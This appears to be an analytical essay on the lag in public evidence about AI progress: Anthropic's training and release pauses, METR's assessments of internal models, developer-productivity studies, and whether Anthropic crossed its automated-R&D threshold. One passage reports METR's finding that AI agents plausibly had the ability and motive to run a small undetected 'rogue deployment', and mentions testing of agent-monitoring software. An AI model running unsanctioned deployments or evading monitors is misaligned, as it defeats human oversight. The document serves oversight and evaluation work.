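On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described several delays of this kind in an essay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models". The pause lasts until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers (filters that detect harmful requests), which he said were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Amodei gave no end date.

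The second delay concerns a model that does not exist yet. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". The main purpose was to gain time to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). He says that no security incident prompted the delay.

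The pause in releases and the six-week delay in pretraining are easy to confuse. CyberScoop reported the six weeks as a delay in releasing Anthropic's latest model, while Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, correctly attributed them to pretraining. The two delays will show up in the release record at different times. Anthropic's longest interval in the table is between 73 and 92 days, so the pause in releases won't look unusual before late January 2027. The pretraining delay will affect a later model. Training a leading model takes about three months, followed by testing and post-training, so a run that starts in January instead of November would probably cause a gap in releases in the spring or later.

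Without Amodei's essay, an outsider who noticed such a gap could not tell whether progress had slowed or only publication had. While a company keeps improving its models without releasing any, the delay grows by a month every month, and the formula above gives an apparent pace of zero.

Even a real pause in training slows progress by less than its full length. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that in the group's model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks this is slightly too low. The figure is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial", but he is comparing them with the few months that usually separate the leading American companies. Both can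 be right, because a delay can take away much of a company's lead while barely changing when the technology becomes dangerous.

Outsiders also can't check how much a pause slows progress. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some new models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another commenter pointed out that the essay describes other sacrifices, including moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work. That makes a purely cosmetic pause less likely, but it doesn't show how much progress was lost.

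The next release gives only weak evidence about what happened during a gap. Suppose a company releases nothing for six months, after a period in which its models' time horizon doubled every four months. The next model's horizon should be 1.5 doublings above the last one's if work continued at full speed, and 0.75 above if it continued at half speed. The difference between two horizons, each with an error of half a doubling, has an error of about 0.7 doublings. One new model could therefore just about rule out a complete standstill, but it could not distinguish full speed from half speed.

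According to Mills, people at both companies are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Companies might still sell products for science or business that use their strongest models. Outsiders could then evaluate the products but could not benchmark the models themselves, so indices such as the ECI would stop at the last public release.

### Testing models before their release

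METR has shown that outsiders can measure internal models without waiting for a release. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). The companies also shared private information, including how they used and monitored AI agents internally and some details of the models' architecture. METR ran six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, such as breaking into METR's own infrastructure. A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents.

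METR's main conclusion was that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. It also found that when progress was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, but they did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgment. These findings cover more than a time horizon does, but it would be hard to calculate a doubling time from them.

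The assessment covered February and March 2026, and METR published it on May 19, fifteen weeks after the start of that period and seven weeks after its end. If capability doubled every two months, by publication it would have grown 3.4-fold since the start and 1.7-fold since the end. Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 on April 23, so much of the head start the assessment could have given outsiders was gone. An assessment of internal models gives outsiders early information only if it is published while the company is still keeping those models to itself.

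Such an assessment would be more useful if repeated. METR says it could assess a company periodically, and considers this much more promising for judging the risk of misaligned AI than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. With quarterly reports and a seven-week lag, the latest published information would never be more than about 4.6 months old. In the worked example, with its two-month doubling time, that means missing at most fivefold growth instead of ninefold. The schedule would also no longer depend on when a company released something, so a pause in releases would not interrupt the series.

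METR depends on the companies' consent. It names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in its pilot assessments, but not xAI or any Chinese developer. Companies may also limit what METR publishes. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

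In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei now proposes to make some of this access compulsory through laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, who are independent experts with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic already works with such evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture. The passages that Lifland quotes would require a risk assessment each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. Measurement would then begin when employees get the model. If the results were published promptly, the period of internal use might no longer delay public information about the model.

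His proposed waiting period could provide the time for that. It would bar a company from using a significantly stronger model to improve its future models for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, which would fill those two weeks and leave no time to write up the results. With a 60-day wait, a report published after seven weeks would appear before the model started to speed up research. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days for every new model would also delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, compared with about two weeks for the 14-day version.

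## Publication lag in studies of how much AI speeds up developers

An evaluator with early access to a model can test what it does alone, but measuring how much it speeds up its users is much harder. Anyone watching for AI R&D automation needs both measurements, because AI systems can speed up research long before they can do it unaided. METR has been trying to measure the speed-up since early 2025, mostly with open-source developers. By the time it published each set of results, developers had stronger tools than the ones it had tested.

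### The trial of early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized controlled trial with sixteen developers. The developers listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix and features to add, in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. Only then did a simulated coin flip decide whether they could use AI for each job, so they couldn't tailor the jobs to the tools.

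When the coin allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported the time each job took, including any changes a reviewer asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour. The trial's main result is the change in average completion time:

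S = (time with AI allowed / time with AI not allowed) − 1

In METR's study of 246 tasks of about two hours each, developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Before the tasks, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The economists and machine-learning experts METR asked for forecasts were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

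The screen recordings suggest that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, but lost time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects and the size of those projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code. They warned that the result might not hold for small new projects or for later models.

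An outside reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, estimates how much the result might change if other researchers repeated the trial. If results varied between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics, repeated trials could find anything from a 55% cut in time to a 193% increase, even with no further progress in AI. The probability that AI slows developers down on average would be 66% to 79%. The trial is therefore good evidence about its sixteen developers but much weaker evidence about AI coding tools in general.

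METR worked quickly by the standards of such research, collecting data from February to June 2025 and publishing in July. Even so, Anthropic released the next generation of its models, Claude 4, in May, while METR was still collecting data.

### Why the follow-up gave no clean estimate

METR began a second trial in August 2025. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues explained why they did not trust its results. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones had completed more than 800 tasks. AI cut completion time by 18% among the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase, and by 4% among the new ones, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero.

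The main problem was that developers increasingly did not want to work without AI. More of them declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty without it.

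A developer's choice of which tasks to submit can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer does two kinds of task that would take up equal amounts of time without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on the first kind and 90% on the second. The overall saving is 50%, but if the developer submits only the first kind, the trial measures 10%.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made more people refuse to take part. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any single task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks the true speed-up is likely larger than the raw figures, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much larger.

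The data show some signs of improvement. If METR's figures are 95% intervals and the two trials are independent, the change from +19% in the first trial to −18% among the returning developers is about 2.3 standard errors. The comparison is imperfect because only ten of the original sixteen developers came back, and those who did not may have included the most enthusiastic users of AI. Three weeks after the update, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This pattern fits METR's explanation, since developers were holding back tasks of this kind.

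Bowley (2026) noted in *METR's developer productivity research* that, despite the warnings, people were already citing the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost, which METR had not claimed.

This flaw gets worse as the tools improve, because developers who gain more from AI are less willing to work without it. That makes it a particular problem for anyone trying to detect an acceleration. METR expects the effect to grow, and in its progress report for that winter it called the method "now unreliable".

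METR listed several alternatives. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, or give everyone the same fixed task. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI. That would stop people from picking tasks, but it would drive away even more of those who rely on AI and make a real effect harder to detect. The other options were questionnaires, tests of AI agents on their own, and records of how people already use AI. METR had tried the last of these a week earlier, when it announced an analysis of 5,305 transcripts of its own staff working with Claude Code, meant to put an upper bound on the time saved.

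### Asking people instead

The survey took much less time. METR questioned 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, between February and April 2026 and published the results on May 11.

It asked about value as well as speed, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If AI doesn't speed up the other 36 hours, the week's work would have taken 156 hours without it, a 3.9-fold gain in speed. But if the website hardly matters, the person has produced only slightly more value.

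The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but the median answers to three differently worded questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of those questions, respondents estimated their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

By those three numbers, the gain grew by 54% in the first year, but respondents expected it to grow by only 25% in the second. At the first year's rate, it would reach 3.1 times by March 2027. A month after METR published the survey, Anthropic released Fable 5, which respondents had not used when they made their forecasts. It scored 65.5% on a coding benchmark where the previous best model had scored 45.3%. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that this was the largest jump the company had recorded between consecutive frontier releases.

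METR gives several reasons for doubting the size of the reported gains. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their own speed in 2025. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may lean toward those with strong views on AI. Differences in wording also led to noticeably different answers to two questions that should have produced matching ones.

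METR does not rule out averages this high. It also asked people what they would give up to keep AI for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. This suggests they believed their own estimates, though METR considers it weak evidence.

### How old the results were

The table measures each result's age from the midpoint of its data collection period. A generation is a new strongest model from Anthropic, whose models most developers in the first trial used. Doublings are of METR's time horizon, at its recent pace of one every 3.6 months. METR did not give an end date for the follow-up's data, so the table assumes December 2025.

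| Result | Data from | Published | Age on publication | Age a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | February–June 2025 | July 2025 | 3 months, 1 generation, 0.8 doublings | 15 months, 7 generations, 4.2 doublings |
| Follow-up | August–December 2025 | February 2026 | 4 months, 2 generations, 1.1 doublings | 16 months, 6 generations by December 2026, 4.4 doublings |
| Survey | February–April 2026 | May 2026 | 2 months, 1 generation, 0.6 doublings | 14 months, 4 generations by December 2026, 3.9 doublings |

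In *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, Dubach cites METR's time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released the newer model 19 days before METR published the follow-up. By then, the best available tool had twelve times the time horizon of the one developers used in the first trial.

The survey's data was only one or two months fresher at publication than the trials' data, and a year later that difference hardly matters. These results become outdated because replacements take so long to appear. METR has published no usable comparison of developers with and without AI since July 2025, so in December 2026 a reader looking for one must rely on data about twenty months old, or 5.6 doublings.

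The old figure is still circulating. On July 24, 2026, the Chinese news portal Sina reported the first trial in an item titled *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), or "Writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19%." Anthropic had released seven stronger models since the middle of that trial.

However, a speed-up grows more slowly than a time horizon. In the year when respondents' reported gain in value rose from 1.3 to 2 times, the horizon doubled more than three times, so reported value rose about 14% per doubling. If that relationship held, an estimate 4.2 doublings old would understate the current gain by a factor of about 1.7, while the horizon itself would have grown 18-fold. With an error of that size, a study can still report a slowdown when developers using current AI would get a speed-up.

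### Trading speed for rigor

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies use both staff surveys and randomized trials. It describes surveys, which Anthropic already runs, as among the most straightforward ways to compare progress in automating safety research with progress in automating capabilities research. It says randomized trials take significantly more effort.

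Luca Righetti helped to test whether AI lets novices do biology laboratory work they otherwise could not, and described the trial in a note for METR (2026). It lasted eight weeks and had 153 participants, but it took four people more than a year of full-time work and cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti thinks the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of people who can run them well, rather than a shortage of money.

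Researchers must also decide how to handle models that change during a study. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run experiments of this kind, and one solution they collected is to use a fixed version of the model throughout. This gives everyone the same treatment but guarantees that the study will describe an old model. METR's first trial let developers choose any tool, which kept the work realistic but made it less clear what the result applied to. Publication is also slow in this field. Paskov and colleagues did their interviews in July and August 2025, and their paper first appeared in March 2026.

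Reusing a fixed set of tasks could make repeated studies cheaper. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes estimating once how long the tasks take people without AI, then timing people on the same tasks with each new model. With 50 tasks of about an hour each, this would cost roughly $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field such as AI research. But nobody checks the estimated baseline against real attempts, which is also a weakness of METR's estimates for its longest tasks.

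METR has now tested a study design that needs no baseline without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on November 30, METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further). Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

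Since every participant has AI, nobody has a reason to refuse. METR could repeat the comparison for each new model and multiply the results, much as statisticians link yearly price changes into an index. But the errors would multiply too, and one task with an easily measured result is weak evidence about research that calls for judgment. The pilot was also out of date when it appeared. Anthropic had released two stronger generations since Fable 5, the latest three weeks earlier, and METR (2026) had judged that one a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results.

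### Yearly reports

Reports that summarize the whole field add another delay because their writers must wait for studies like these. Stanford University's AI Index comes out each April and mostly covers data up to the end of the previous year, so its figures are more than three months old on publication and about fifteen months old just before the next edition.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a shorter lag. The first edition was finished on December 5, 2024 and published in late January 2025. Between those dates, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model strong enough that Bengio added a note about them. From October 2025, the team also published shorter updates between editions because it considered the field too fast-moving for a single yearly publication. Without these updates, readers would have waited until the second edition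 in February 2026, when the evidence in the first was fourteen months old. The first update reduced that to ten months for the subjects it covered.

### Can a late estimate correct a quick one?

A careful study may be worth waiting for even if its number is out of date, because it can show how wrong quicker indicators are. OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but in the biology trial, novices with AI were not significantly better at completing the laboratory tasks from start to finish. METR similarly found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes by recent AI agents that pass a popular coding benchmark's tests.

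Counts of code also need correcting. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Developers wrote more code, but the output of finished software did not rise as much, because code review became a bottleneck when they used AI agents.

Developers in METR's first trial believed AI had cut their time by 20%, which would have made them 1.25 times as fast, but they actually worked at 0.84 times their normal speed. They had overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting the threefold gain in speed from the 2026 survey by the same factor leaves a twofold gain, which is still large.

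This works only if people in 2026 exaggerate as much as those sixteen developers did in 2025. Dubach argues that the gap between perceived and measured speed is more robust than the 19% figure, and that it replicates. METR knows of no study besides its own that measured both in the same people. The survey gives Dubach some support, since respondents' estimate of 1.3 times for March 2025 is close to what developers in the trial believed at the time and far from what METR measured. More than half a year after the trial was published, it had apparently not changed how people remembered that period.

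If people exaggerate their gains by the same factor every year, the factor cancels out when one year's answer is divided by another's, and the estimated growth is still correct. But if they overstated their gains by a factor of 1.5 in 2025 and 1.8 in 2026, the true gain would have grown by 28% over the year instead of the self-reported 54%. Only another trial could distinguish these cases, and the follow-up that might have done so failed. The first trial is a good reason to distrust the size of self-reported gains, but it cannot show whether their growth is real.

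Righetti proposes running trials about every six months to check the benchmarks that companies run on every model. If each trial's data were three months old on publication, like those of METR's first, they would be nine months old just before the next trial was published. In nine months, the horizon would double 2.5 times at the recent pace, or 4.5 times if it doubled every two months. He adds that waiting this long is acceptable only when a company can still undo a release or tighten its safeguards, which it cannot do after publishing a model's weights.

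## How long it took to establish the speed-up at Anthropic

Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast around October 2025, and the first outside estimate of the speed-up came out about thirteen months later, on November 5, 2026. This case is a good test of how late news of an acceleration reaches the public, because Anthropic had written down what kind of speed-up it would treat as serious, and the company, METR and several critics then published judgements, on known dates, about whether it had happened.

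### The threshold

The rule is part of Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In March 2025, the company gave "dramatic acceleration" a separate threshold. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 gives two ways to meet the current threshold for automated AI R&D. Either the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation.

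To call an acceleration dramatic, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and at double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automation rather than more staff or compute, and that the trend would lead to even faster progress if it continued.

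Doubling the rate of AI progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute grows threefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 81-fold. If compute still grew threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which would take three years at their former rate. Anthropic therefore warns that doubling the rate of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

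The policy requires little proof. The new rate only has to be expected, and its cause only has to be plausible. The old rate must have lasted three generations, but the policy sets no minimum duration for the new one.

### What Anthropic reported

In February 2026 Anthropic published its first Risk Report, the account of its models' dangers and its precautions that the policy requires. The report concluded that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating R&D in any field. In a review published on May 8, METR accepted this conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate. METR criticized a staff survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but later evidence, including its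 own tests of Opus 4.6, persuaded it.

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. METR later dated the start of the faster pace to about four months earlier. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

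Part of that monitoring uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains how AECI combines about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks with Epoch AI's public data. Few scores connect the internal and public parts, so AECI points are not directly comparable with ECI points. To look for an acceleration, Anthropic fits a two-piece line to the scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one to get the slope ratio.

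The first visible sign of the speed-up came with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's earlier models had gained about 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above their trend line, or about five months ahead of it. But Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error. Anthropic had fitted the line to its models up to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, so its calculation that spring counted several months of what METR later called the faster period as part of the old trend.

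Todd suggested at the time that Anthropic, which had lagged on the ECI, might simply have caught up. Mythos Preview also cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, a sign that it may have been about five times as large.

Estimates of staff productivity were more dramatic. Anthropic reported a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that AI was very unlikely to be worth as much as having every employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. In July, Kwa (2026) analyzed Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagreed. Even doubled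 output would not have met the threshold under Anthropic's rule.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the second Risk Report to August 14 and its cutoff to July 15. In the report, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an unreleased model it had no plans to ship. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the company's position as being that research had become significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, found the company noticeably less sure about this risk than before, because its best tests of research tasks had saturated.

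The public version of Anthropic's August report left out some of the company's views on the factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR, which read the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

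Anthropic's published estimates then moved closer to two in its system cards. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the card for Opus 5.5 in late September and about 1.7 in the card for its small Haiku model. In early November the company told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked on their assessment at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took two and a half full-time people, who interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment. It could not try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse its requests.

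METR's main measurement is the AECI slope ratio. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but leaves out other important sources of error, including the choice of models. METR also varied its assumptions, such as how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, and got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores are not enough to determine whether Anthropic sped up slightly or nearly tripled its pace.

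When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understate what its models could do, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR therefore based its judgement on more than AECI. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out the limit to well-specified tasks, summarizing the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. AECI tracks work that a computer or an answer key can check, and METR is unsure how far the gains extend beyond such work.

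Most of METR's other evidence is secret. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it could only list the kinds of evidence Anthropic redacted, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive. METR wrote that readers now had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

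That judgement warrants some caution. One member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. Anthropic also withdrew midway from a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety research. Still, METR disclosed all this itself, and the August report had already given a private figure close to METR's.

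### What the unreleased models added

METR dated each internal model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it. This put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as public ones and changed the shape of the trend.

Mowshowitz notes that, from the public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The internal models stayed on a steeper trend line, which made a lasting change in pace more plausible. Including them also raised the estimate from 1.7 in the Haiku card to 1.9.

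They do not rule out a mixture of the two. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data quite well. In METR's graph, the later trend rises 29 points a year. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at that rate. The internal models therefore contributed mainly by adding data points to a short series, and less by showing a large hidden lead.

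### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence on this question and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

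The interviews show how AI could have helped. According to Brinsa, one researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, the average answer in October was that the best internal model made people about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

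In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a figure near 12 is less absurd than it looks. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She reasons that capability comes from both training compute and better algorithms, so if training compute grows as before, doubling the overall pace of progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If each matters equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, and labour must become 4 to 9 times as productive. Each further improvement is also harder to find, so keeping up the faster pace for months requires a larger increase, perhaps tenfold.

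The calculation changes if Anthropic also gave its researchers more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it had every reason to, since faster researchers have more ideas to test. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration. In Tadepalli's full calculation, AI's share falls below half. Equal growth in compute would also weaken Cotra's inference, because labour would then need to become only 2 to 3 times as productive to speed up algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times. This objection concerns the compute that researchers use to test ideas, so METR's finding about training compute does not address it.

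But if Anthropic bought more compute for experiments because AI gave its researchers more to test, the purchase was partly an effect of AI. Under the policy, automation only has to plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a share somewhat below half could still qualify. Tadepalli's result matters more for the future, because it would mean that progress depends more on how fast Anthropic can add chips.

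A different objection concerns the starting point of the comparison. In a reply to METR's findings on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 speed-up appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, also by a factor of about two, and the change also appears on the public ECI. Each company therefore sped up once, at different times. Both speed-ups may come from the large-scale use of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make models reason, which Anthropic would have adopted later.

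This reading fits the lower ratio for all developers. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it includes the period when OpenAI was already moving faster, and the field as a whole would show a smaller change in October 2025 than Anthropic does. METR says that an unusually slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025, or more tuning to benchmarks since then, could have inflated its estimate.

The cause of the present pace is harder to establish. METR agrees that AI may not have started the acceleration and argues only that AI is now the main reason it continues. Its evidence for this is redacted, so outsiders can't compare it with nostalgebraist's account. It is fairly well established that Anthropic's models have improved faster since late 2025 on tasks with checkable results. The size of the change is less certain, and the claim about AI's share of it rests largely on METR's word.

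### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Cotra concludes from METR's findings and the text of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, because progress had roughly doubled and automation was plausibly a large part of the reason.

On the same day as its assessment, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers an earlier date. METR agrees that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls the company's early warning threshold.

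Anthropic's public wording moved from "not yet" in August to "may imminently" in early November. Its private view in August, that a speed-up of more than two was plausible, was already close to METR's view of the same models. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the wording suggests, and concerns how certain a company must be before it declares a threshold crossed when its estimate is almost exactly at that threshold. Since the policy uses the words "expect" and "plausible", Cotra's reading seems closer to its text than Anthropic's. But a slope ratio of 1.9, with alternative estimates as low as 1.1, does not make Anthropic's hesitation unreasonable.

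The speed-up so far doesn't show whether progress will keep accelerating. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The details of that analysis are also redacted.

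### Where the thirteen months went

The table counts time from mid-October 2025. It shows how many times METR's time horizon would double in that time at its recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. That pace is for the field as a whole, and Anthropic's may have been faster.

| Date | Statement | Months since the change | Doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic: risk from automated R&D very low | about 4 | 1.1 | 2-fold |
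| April 2026 | Anthropic: Mythos Preview well above trend | 6 | 1.6 | 3-fold |
| May 8 | METR: February evidence inadequate | 7 | 1.9 | 4-fold |
| August 14 | Anthropic: much faster, not yet twofold | 10 | 2.8 | 7-fold |
| Late September | Anthropic: at least 1.5 times as fast | 11 | 3.1 | 9-fold |
| Early November | Anthropic: "may imminently meet" the threshold | 12.7 | 3.5 | 11-fold |
| November 5 | METR: about twice as fast; plausibly crossed by July | 12.7 | 3.5 | 11-fold |

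By the time METR published, an extrapolation of Anthropic's old rate would have been too low by nearly a year of ordinary progress. The first account of the 2024 speed-up took longer, appearing 20 months after the fitted break. This time an index already existed, and Anthropic was looking for a change.

Most of the delay came from waiting for enough data points. METR's two slopes, about 15 points a year and then 29, differ by 1.2 points a month. Suppose each score has an error of two points, like Epoch AI's scores for models from 2024, and a new top model arrives every two months. By the earlier formula for the error of a slope, the difference exceeds two standard errors at the fourth new model. The fourth new model after October 2025 was the Fable 5 generation, in June 2026, so an analyst with perfect access could have reported the change after about eight months. Even that estimate is optimistic,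 because scores jumped at Mythos Preview and it took further models to distinguish a jump from a steeper line.

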